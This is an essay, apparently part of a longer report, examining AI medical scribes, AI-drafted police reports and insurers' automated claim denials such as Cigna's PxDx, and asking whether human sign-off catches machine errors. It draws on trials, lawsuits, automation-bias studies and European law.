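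The note also justifies the bill. American insurers pay for outpatient visits at several levels, and the level depends on how complicated the doctor's decisions were or how much time she spent. If a man comes in about his knee and she also adjusts his diabetes drugs, she can often charge for a more complex visit, provided the note shows that she did so. This gives her a financial reason to record everything she did, and also tempts her to exaggerate a little.

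If the patient complains or sues, often long after the doctor has forgotten the visit, the note is evidence of what happened. Like a stop report, it carries weight because it was written before the dispute. An entry such as "abdomen soft, not tender" may be the only evidence that she examined him.

Writing the note may also make the clinician think, because she has to decide what she believes before she can record a diagnosis and her reasons for it. In doing so, she may notice a symptom that doesn't fit. This effect is the hardest to measure, and even the antibiotic trial couldn't isolate it.

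### What the system logs

Besides the note itself, an electronic health record system logs who opened a patient's file and when, the time of each entry, and usually the earlier versions of edited notes. US privacy rules require hospitals to have some means of recording and examining this activity. Hospitals use the access logs to catch staff who look up a neighbour or a celebrity.

In a lawsuit, lawyers can compare this metadata with the note. Suppose a doctor wrote that she had checked a man's blood test before sending him home. If the log shows that she first opened the result two days later, after an ambulance had brought him back, the note is wrong. The edit history could also reveal that she added a warning about side effects after his complaint arrived. Metadata can clear a doctor too, for example by showing that the laboratory filed the result after the patient had left. But it shows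 only that someone using her account opened a result, not that she read or understood it.

Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, used such data to study an AI scribe in 14 emergency departments of Inova, a health system in Virginia. For each note, they could tell whether the scribe had drafted it, how many characters the clinician typed, and how long she spent editing, excluding pauses longer than a minute. An investigator could check the same things for a single disputed note. If a doctor signed a long draft ten seconds after it appeared, she almost certainly hadn't read it, but the hospital can prove this only if it logged when the draft appeared.

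### Copied notes

Many notes were poor before AI, partly because electronic records let doctors copy yesterday's note into today's. Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017) analysed more than 23,000 hospital progress notes at the University of California, San Francisco. In a typical note, the clinician had typed 18 percent of the text and copied 46 percent, and the software had imported the rest from elsewhere in the record.

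Copying takes very little thought, and it makes a note less useful for every purpose. The next doctor has to find one new sentence among pages of old ones, and a wrong diagnosis can pass from note to note for years. A copied examination is no evidence that anyone examined the patient that day, though the hospital may bill as if someone had.

AI scribes may reduce copied text, because a draft based on today's conversation removes much of the reason to copy. At Inova, 9.4 percent of AI-assisted notes contained copied text, compared with 18.3 percent of the others. Clinicians chose when to use the scribe and used it for only 8.6 percent of notes, so part of the gap could come from the kind of patient they used it for. Even so, the fair comparison is with the notes doctors were actually writing, and about a fifth of those in these departments contained copied text.

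### From the recording to the signature

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how emergency doctors at Stanford use Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot. The doctor records the conversation on her phone. Software transcribes and summarises it, and within minutes of the recording ending, fills in four parts of the note: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. She edits the text and signs it. Another section of the note contains a statement that she told the patient about the recording and reviewed the draft.

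A microphone can't pick up what a doctor feels when she presses on an abdomen, so she has to say her findings aloud or type them in afterwards. The same limit leads Axon to tell officers to narrate what they see.

Hospitals reliably keep the signed note, but often not the recording or transcript used to draft it. Some tools may not store either one, according to GAO, and vendors differ in how long they keep data. There are good reasons to delete a recording of someone describing an addiction or a miscarriage, since hackers could steal it and patients may say less if they know it will be kept. But a hospital that deletes the audio may have no way to check the note against what was said, whereas a police department that discards Draft One's first draft still has the body-camera recording.

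The first draft may be hard to get from the vendor. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The vendor calculated how much of each draft the doctors had changed, but because of technical problems the hospital got this figure for only 960 of them. California's police must keep their first drafts, but what happens to a scribe's draft depends largely on the product and the hospital's contract.

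### A quarter of an hour

Hospitals buy scribes mainly to save doctors time and reduce burnout, and two randomised trials have tested whether the scribes do. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 doctors to DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or no scribe. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial in Wisconsin in which 66 practitioners received a scribe in three waves, in random order, so that those still waiting served as the comparison.

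The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), was not randomised. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, before and after the scribes were introduced, at five American academic health systems.

| Study | Time | Exhaustion and burnout |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | 9.5% less time writing notes with Nabla; no significant change with DAX Copilot | Scores improved somewhat with both products |
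| Afshar and Baumann | About 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day | Share with high work exhaustion 56.1% without the scribe, 35.4% with it |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 16.0 minutes less on notes and 13.4 less in the record overall, per eight scheduled patient hours | Not measured |

The 13-minute saving is about 3 percent of the time that clinicians in the five-site study spent in the electronic record before they adopted a scribe, which was more than seven hours for every eight hours of scheduled patients. The main analysis found no significant fall in after-hours work. Some alternative analyses did, including one that left out Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that supplied most of the comparison clinicians. In Wisconsin, the apparent fall in after-hours work was no longer significant once the researchers removed the most extreme 3 percent of observations.

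An average across everyone with access to a scribe understates how much time it saves frequent users. Clinicians who used it for at least half their visits saved 27 minutes on notes, but only about a third of adopters used it that much. The scribe may suit these clinicians best, so others might not save as much time by using it more.

The evidence on burnout is more encouraging but less certain. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a 2025 study at several health systems, found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days. The study had no comparison group, and people who volunteer for a new tool may want it to work. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pooled many such studies, rates the certainty of the evidence as limited for burnout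 and low for time savings.

Scribes save doctors little time, but doctors like them very much, most likely because using one changes how they spend the consultation. Inova's patients gave their doctor the top rating for taking time to listen in 82.0 percent of cases with the scribe and 76.6 percent without it, though they were not significantly more likely to recommend the doctor. In interviews, Wisconsin's patients described doctors who looked at them instead of the screen and asked more open questions, but only 20 of the 856 patients invited took part, so their views may not be typical. A patient who feels able to mention one more symptom may get better care, and the note can be fuller because the symptom is also in the recording.

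### What goes wrong in the drafts

The most detailed count of errors comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of real doctors with actors playing patients, and the researchers wrote others. AI models searched the notes for errors, and two different models then tried to refute each reported error. At least one error survived in 31.3 percent of the notes.

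Some of these errors could hurt someone. A doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the note listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead the next doctor to withhold a drug the patient would need in a heart attack. On a telephone call, a doctor said that she would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still described a rash under physical examination, where a court would expect to find the doctor's own observations.

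One scribe often left out the working diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient, so the next doctor would see the advice in the note but not the reason for it.

These are errors in unedited drafts, and the scribes had no access to patients' records. A hospital's own system would have supplied names and dates, and leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the share of faulty notes to 24.8 percent. The count also depends heavily on the reviewer's standard. Fox and colleagues found that the same AI reviewer accepted 79 percent of the suspected errors under a lenient instruction and 9.3 percent under a strict one. They estimate that between 28 and 97 percent of notes would contain an error, depending on the standard. A vendor's advertised error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor also explains how it counted errors.

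The Davis doctors, who judged 356 of their own drafts, reported lower rates. They found omissions in 18 percent and invented statements in 11.5 percent, and thought that 5.3 percent contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. They typically reviewed each draft from memory, about four hours after the visit. A doctor can easily spot a diabetes diagnosis that her patient doesn't have, but she won't notice that the draft omits a complaint she has also forgotten, so the true rate of omissions is probably higher.

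AI drafts also score lower than notes that people write carefully. UW Medicine reports that researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standard consultations to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, then had raters score the notes without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human-Generated Visit Notes*. The test somewhat favored the clinicians, who had no patient to look after while they listened and no others waiting. It also left out the editing that an AI draft is supposed to get.

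### Whether doctors correct them

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and medicine, cites a study in which human editing cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. The paper also warns that omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

How much doctors edit the drafts varies widely. At Davis they changed a median of 9 percent of the words and signed 14.9 percent of the notes without changing anything. One doctor changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words, and another changed 69.3 percent. Doctors may leave a draft unedited because it needs no changes, since they found no fault with two-thirds of the drafts they judged. Comparing each doctor's judgment of a draft with her edits to it would show whether she corrected the drafts she knew were wrong,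 but the hospital has only begun to study how the two relate.

Doctors also differ in what they change. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* found that doctors in a Melbourne emergency department added a median of 50 words per note and deleted none. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), doctors mostly cut and reorganised. The additions in Melbourne are consistent with drafts that leave things out. It would be more worrying if doctors filled gaps but rarely removed sentences the software had made up.

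The number of words a doctor changes in an AI-drafted note doesn't show how much her edits matter. A doctor who writes "possible pneumonia" is telling the next doctor to keep looking, so if the draft leaves out "possible" and she doesn't add it back, the next doctor may stop looking.

Scrutiny seems to make doctors edit more carefully. In the interviews behind *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, doctors whose notes faced closer checks from insurers or lawyers, and whose cases needed more complicated reasoning, described spending more effort on corrections. These are self-reports, and difficult cases need more editing anyway, but the finding fits the evidence from police and antibiotic prescribing that people take more care over what they expect someone to read. Doctors also edited the assessment and plan most heavily. They set out their reasoning in that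 part of the note, so many evidently still do some of that reasoning themselves.

Doctors may edit less as they get used to a scribe, as automation bias would predict, but this is still an open question. The Davis pilot lasted two months, and the five-site study has solid estimates for only about five months after adoption. A hospital could track each doctor's share of unedited notes, as Taylor and colleagues recommend, but a rising share could also mean that the drafts had improved. To tell the difference, the hospital would need to keep the recordings and have reviewers compare them with a sample of signed notes.

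Afshar and Baumann point out that vendors update AI scribes without notice, so the product in week 15 may not behave like the one in week 2. A doctor who learned in spring that drafts rarely get doses wrong could be relying on different software by autumn.

Neither randomised trial tested whether doctors reason better or worse when they don't write the note themselves. This matters most for doctors in training, who learn partly by writing notes, but only 37 of the 1,809 adopters in the five-site study were residents.

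### Longer notes and larger bills

AI scribes tend to make notes longer. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study that found slightly less time spent on documentation but more text in the notes. The next doctor may therefore lose some of the time the writer saves, because there is more to read.

Longer notes can also support larger bills. In the five-site study, using an AI scribe was associated with about $167 more revenue per clinician per month at Medicare rates, from slightly more visits, higher billing levels or both. Advisory Board (2026) reports that UCSF researchers found a gain of roughly $3,000 a year per doctor. UCSF says it is unclear whether its doctors were providing more care or coding the same care differently.

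Insurers believe the second explanation. OPEN MINDS's *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million* describes an analysis of Blue Cross Blue Shield claims that linked $663 million of inpatient spending over three years to AI coding tools, and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending to more aggressive coding. Insurers stand to gain from this conclusion, and their figures cover more than scribes. Advisory Board quotes Caroline Pearson, director of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, as saying that investors, insurers and providers all privately agreed that scribes were raising billing levels.

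Hospitals have the opposite interest. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to other causes, including an ageing population. But patients are also getting older at hospitals without scribes, so it is more useful to look at whether billing rises after a hospital adopts one. Trilliant Health, a data company, found more high-level outpatient codes at six health systems that had adopted scribes, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*. Its chief research officer, Allison Oakes, argues in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that doctors had probably underbilled before because their notes left out work they had done.

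The extra billing that comes with AI-drafted notes may be honest. In Wisconsin, professional coders checked 6,110 notes and rated how well the billed diagnoses matched them on a ten-point scale. AI-drafted notes scored 6.87, and notes written by people scored 5.94. But this check would miss an AI scribe that recorded counselling the doctor never gave, because the bill and the note would still agree. An auditor would have to compare the note with what happened during the visit, so hospitals that want to defend their bills have a reason to keep at least a sample of recordings.

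### Consent and responsibility

Medical regulators hold the person who signs the note responsible for it. The US Federation of State Medical Boards took this position on doctors' use of AI in 2024. Ahpra, which regulates health professionals in Australia, tells them to check the accuracy of what an AI scribe produces and warns that recording a patient without consent may be a crime.

In practice, consent is usually a quick spoken question. BiotechHunter's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*, a copy of the Los Angeles trial's registry entry, states that doctors had to ask each patient and that the researchers tracked refusals. In the Wisconsin trial, only 22 patients refused, or 0.08 percent. Most people probably don't mind, but it is awkward to refuse a doctor who is about to examine you. GAO warns that outside trials, patients may not always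 know they are being recorded. If a sentence confirming that the patient was told is added to the note automatically, it proves as little as the box Propel's AI agent ticked for its invented applicant.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found scribes mistranscribing drug names and diagnoses. None of the 27 scribes in use in Britain is regulated as a medical device. This leaves the doctor's signature as the main safeguard, and she has roughly until the next patient comes in to check the draft.

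Patients can also check the notes, because they were in the room and have every reason to care. Since 2021, American patients have had a right to read most of their notes online for free. A patient can't judge a differential diagnosis, but he will know that nobody examined his rash or that he isn't allergic to aspirin. A hospital could ask him to check the facts, keep the recording for a month or so in case he and the doctor disagree, and then delete it. This would catch some mistakes before they reached another doctor, but it would rarely help in a lawsuit, because most suits are filed much later.

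## Human approval of documents prepared by machines

Doctors and police officers who sign AI drafts were present at the events the drafts describe. But a sergeant reading a patrol report, an insurer's doctor denying a claim, and many other reviewers approve documents about people they have never met. When software prepares these documents, laws and agency policies often treat human approval as the main safeguard. How much this approval protects people depends first on how many documents each reviewer has to approve.

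### Eight hours for 40 documents or 800

A reviewer's time per document is her working hours divided by the number of documents. The number of errors that get past her is

$$\text{errors passed} = N \times e \times (1 - d)$$

where $N$ is the number of documents, $e$ is the share that contain an error, and $d$ is the share of those errors that she catches.

Suppose a supervisor has eight hours a day to review 40 documents that her staff wrote. The office buys a drafting tool, and she now receives 800 a day. The error and detection rates below are invented, and the tool's error rate is generously set at half the staff's.

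| | Staff write 40 | Software drafts 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per document | 12 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Share with an error ($e$) | 10% | 5% |
| Share of errors caught ($d$) | 80% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 3.2 | 8 |
| Errors passed | 0.8 | 32 |

In 36 seconds a supervisor can read about 140 words, fewer than Draft One's shortest report contains, so detection has to fall sharply in a case like this. To pass no more errors than before, the supervisor would have to catch 98 percent of them in that time.

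The total of 32 makes the change look worse than it is, since the office now serves 20 times as many people, some of whom might otherwise have waited months. The chance that any one document goes out wrong has doubled, from 2 to 4 percent. A more accurate tool can make up for a weak reviewer. If the tool's error rate fell to 2.5 percent, the chance would return to 2 percent, even with the supervisor catching only a fifth of the errors.

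When reviews are very short, the share of errors a reviewer catches, $d$, is probably about proportional to the time she spends on each document, $t$, so $d = kt$ with $k$ constant. If she has $H$ hours for $N$ documents with an average of $e$ errors each, then $t = H/N$, and she catches $N \times e \times kH/N = ekH$ errors. This number doesn't depend on $N$, so she catches as many errors in 8,000 documents as in 800, and every additional error passes. At either volume, an agency can truthfully announce that a person reviews every document.

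### A blind test of police supervisors

The formula treats catching an error as equivalent to rejecting the document, but a reviewer can doubt a document and still sign it. Adams and colleagues (2026) tested how police supervisors handle AI-assisted reports. They took 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them written with Draft One, and showed them to 92 supervisors ranked sergeant or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The supervisors made 354 evaluations without knowing which reports involved AI.

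The reviewers did no better than chance at telling which reports were AI-assisted. They approved about 22 percent of each kind, which matches earlier estimates of how often real reports pass at the first attempt. But they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4 times in 100). According to Adams's summary, which the ACLU quotes, this difference would move a typical report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile.

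The accuracy result is only suggestive. The supervisors rated several qualities, and the overall score showed no difference. If the six ratings were independent, the chance that at least one would reach this level by luck would be about 21 percent. All six estimates pointed the same way, but they are not independent evidence, because a supervisor who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything.

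The supervisors also judged accuracy only by reading the reports, and nobody checked them against the footage, so the study measured how accurate the reports seemed.

The approval rate is the more troubling result. The supervisors sent back 78 percent of the reports they read, which would suggest careful review, but they approved AI-assisted reports at the same rate as the others, even though they rated them less accurate and less complete. Gaps are to be expected from software that works only from audio. The supervisors' ratings did not follow readability either, although the AI-assisted reports used longer words and were measurably harder to read. The ACLU takes the accuracy ratings as a sign that AI doesn't fool experienced managers. That may be true of their opinions, but a report goes on to the prosecutor once a supervisor approves it.

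Supervisors who know about the tool may judge reports more generously than blind reviewers do. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) surveyed officers and supervisors in a department that had just run a trial of AI report writing. The supervisors said the reports had improved in quality and completeness, but the blind reviewers did not find these improvements.

Polished writing may explain part of this. Atlassian, a company that sells workplace software, asked 903 office workers to evaluate a proposal with two basic flaws. Those who read a version polished by AI were less likely to spot the flaws and less willing to criticise, but labelling it "Early Draft" almost removed the effect. Atlassian ran the experiment itself, using a business document. The label also marked the work as unfinished, not as written with help from AI.

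### Signing denials in batches

The best-known case of bulk approval involves rule-based software that is much older than today's language models. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum, describes a system that the American health insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna listed which diagnoses justified certain tests and treatments. When a claim didn't match the list, software marked it for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require such a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

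According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records. If so, more time would hardly have helped, because the doctors lacked the facts that could show a denial to be wrong.

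In one case, Cigna denied coverage of a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain. The test had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his file and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

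Before PxDx, rejecting a claim could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars in staff time, so it often paid small claims without reviewing them. The expense of a proper review protected patients, though nobody had designed it to. Once a doctor could sign a denial in a second, small claims became worth denying. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list would lead it to deny over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. Defenders of stop reports worry about the same loss of friction, but here an insurer gained from it directly.

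Cigna disputes much of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their cases, Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment of valid claims, that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate, and that its doctors check the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they approve a denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It also points out that the reviews happen after treatment, so a denial costs patients money but does not prevent them from getting care.

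A reasonable defence of Cigna is that a doctor's glance adds almost nothing when a rule only compares two codes. In that case the company might as well automate the denial and defend the list. But then it couldn't say that a doctor had judged the treatment unnecessary, and its plans promised that judgement.

On 31 March 2025, federal judge Dale Drozd in California allowed part of a proposed class action over Cigna's use of an algorithm to deny health claims to proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the plans required a medical director to decide what was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the software, called PxDx. Drozd found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He dismissed the claim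 for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment, and he removed three plaintiffs whose claims had not gone through PxDx.

The court ruled only on whether the case could continue, not on whether Cigna broke the law. When the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and a trial was scheduled for November 2027. The ruling also rests on the wording of particular health plans, which an insurer could rewrite.

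### Requiring a doctor by law

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, makes the requirement harder to avoid. Insurers may use AI in reviewing care, but the software may not deny, delay or modify treatment based on medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another competent health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A reviewer who saw only two codes would struggle to meet that standard. But the law sets no minimum review time and no daily limit on cases per doctor, so regulators would have to examine the insurer's logs to check whether reviewers had considered this information.

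Fear of losing their job can also make reviewers agree with the software. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an elderly patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) reported that the proposed class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states. According to the complaint, staff had to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length and could lose their jobs for deviating. Applied to a single 20-day stay, that limit allows a difference of less than five hours. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides care planning and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules. In February 2025 a judge allowed the claims for breach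 of contract to proceed.

The lawsuit's most quoted figure, a 90 percent error rate, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Out of 1,000 denials, that would mean two appeals, roughly two reversals, and almost no information about the other 998. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably lower than 90 percent, but nobody can tell how much lower without reviewing a random sample of denials.

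Cigna expected about 5 percent of patients to appeal PxDx denials. After the investigation, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of a House committee, wrote to Cigna about how often appeals led to reversals in its plans for older people. ProPublica put that rate at about 80 percent. The same caution applies to the 80 percent figure.

The US government has since taken up this model too. In January 2026, Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Technology companies use AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare should cover certain procedures it considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse coverage.

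The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves, and they also supply the clinicians who sign the refusals. The same company therefore prepares a refusal, approves it and gains from it, which separation of duties is meant to prevent. Medicare adjusts the payment for quality, and it has a real spending problem, having spent billions on skin substitutes of doubtful value. Paying a fixed fee per case, or having another body's clinicians sign the refusals, would keep the software's benefits without this conflict.

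### Why reviewers defer

Automation bias makes people miss problems that a machine fails to flag, and follow its advice when better evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found both errors in a simulated flight task, where volunteers with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than volunteers with no aid.

Professional experience gives only partial protection against a machine's errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

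Evidence from public administration is less alarming. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people made a mock personnel decision after receiving advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, though they may have deferred too much to both.

In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it fitted stereotypes about a group, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. A reviewer who overrides the machine only for people she sympathises with makes the outcome less fair, even if each override seems kind. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefits fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest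 the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

Deference can also grow with use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When such a system then made a mistake, the people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A short pilot, when the tool is new and staff are curious, would therefore overestimate how well staff will check its output a year later. Spatola also cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided.

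Reviewers sometimes catch a machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-abuse hotline see a computer's risk score before deciding whether to investigate a call. A technical fault once made the system show wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Because this happened in real work, it is better evidence than a laboratory task. The staff also had their own information from the caller and the family's records, which Cigna's doctors reportedly lacked.

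A reviewer can also spoil correct documents, which the formula above ignores. If she wrongly changes a share $f$ of the correct ones, the total number of wrong documents becomes

$$N e (1-d) + N (1-e) f$$

If software prepares 800 documents with a 5 percent error rate, and a reviewer corrects 20 percent of the wrong ones but introduces errors into 2 percent of the correct ones, about 47 documents end up wrong, compared with 40 without review. Review reduces errors only if $ed$ is larger than $(1-e)f$, where $e$ is the software's error rate, $d$ is the share of wrong documents the reviewer corrects, and $f$ is the share of correct documents she makes wrong. This is harder to achieve as the software improves. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help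 when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Agencies may still want a person to take responsibility for a decision, but they can't assume that she makes it more accurate.

### When a human decision counts as one

European law has had to define how much a person must contribute to a decision. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A contract, a law or the person's explicit consent can justify an exception, with safeguards. For a contract or consent, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

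Because the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations are tempted to add a person who signs. Guidance from European data-protection regulators therefore does not count token review as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to Uber, which had blocked drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

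In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice reasoned that the woman would otherwise have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank could not have explained the score.

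The ruling's test for human involvement is its effect on outcomes, which is harder to fake than a signature. The ruling also covers the people who built the score. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that review at the end of a process misses them, because choices about data and objectives have already shaped every output by then. But a low rate of overrides can't by itself prove that no person is making the decisions, as at any checkpoint where refusals are rare.

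Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, doubts that such rules can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require. He also argues that the requirement can make a faulty system seem acceptable, since an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human reviewer. Green would have agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then seek public approval on that basis. The Allegheny case suggests that his view of reviewers is somewhat too pessimistic. But his demand for evidence is hard to dispute, and few of the arrangements described here would have met it.

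When approval fails, the person who signed is the easiest to blame. In Elish's account of the "moral crumple zone" (2019), blaming that person also protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected, leaving pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude to deal with a confusing situation.

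When an officer blames the software in court, nobody takes responsibility. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast for justice professionals, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn imagines such an officer answering, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it."

### Making approval count

One remedy is to review fewer documents, but more carefully. The supervisor with 800 drafts could pick 40 at random and spend 12 minutes on each. On the figures above, she would catch one or two errors, fewer than by skimming all 800. But she would learn how often the tool is wrong, which she can't learn by skimming. If 5 percent of drafts contain an error, there is a 13 percent chance that a sample of 40 contains none, but over a week of samples that chance is close to zero.

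Sampling helps the people whose documents she didn't open only if the office stops or rechecks the batch when she finds errors. It therefore suits decisions that grant people's requests. If 80 of the 800 documents are adverse decisions, she could spend five minutes reading each of those and still have over an hour to sample the rest.

Random checks can also deter wrongdoing. Brazil's federal government chose municipalities for audit by public lottery, and Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent. Unlike the mayors, software has no career to lose, so checking a sample of its drafts improves them only if the people who run it have to answer for the results. Checking a sample of the *approvals* should work more like the Brazilian audits, because the reviewers' own work is being checked. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that volunteers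 showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy.

Draft One offers a crude form of planted errors. Airport security has used the technique for longer, with software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to address people's tendency to miss rare things. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people searching simulated luggage missed far more targets when targets were rare than when they were common. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback restored their performance for a while. As drafting tools improve and errors become rarer, reviewers will need planted errors more.

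Planted errors can also be used to estimate $d$, the reviewer's detection rate. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors among the drafts, and the reviewer finds 16 of them along with 24 genuine ones. Her detection rate is about 80 percent, so the drafts probably contained around 30 genuine errors, of which she missed about six. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and absurd errors such as spying squirrels are easier to spot.

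Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways to make people think first. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. An independent first judgement is therefore most useful when the reviewer has information that the software lacks.

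A police officer has usually witnessed the events she reports, so Adams, on the RTI podcast, wants her to give her own account before she sees the machine's draft. He would then have her edit every sentence of the draft. A sergeant who wasn't at the scene could do something comparable by watching a few minutes of footage before opening the report, though only for a sample of reports.

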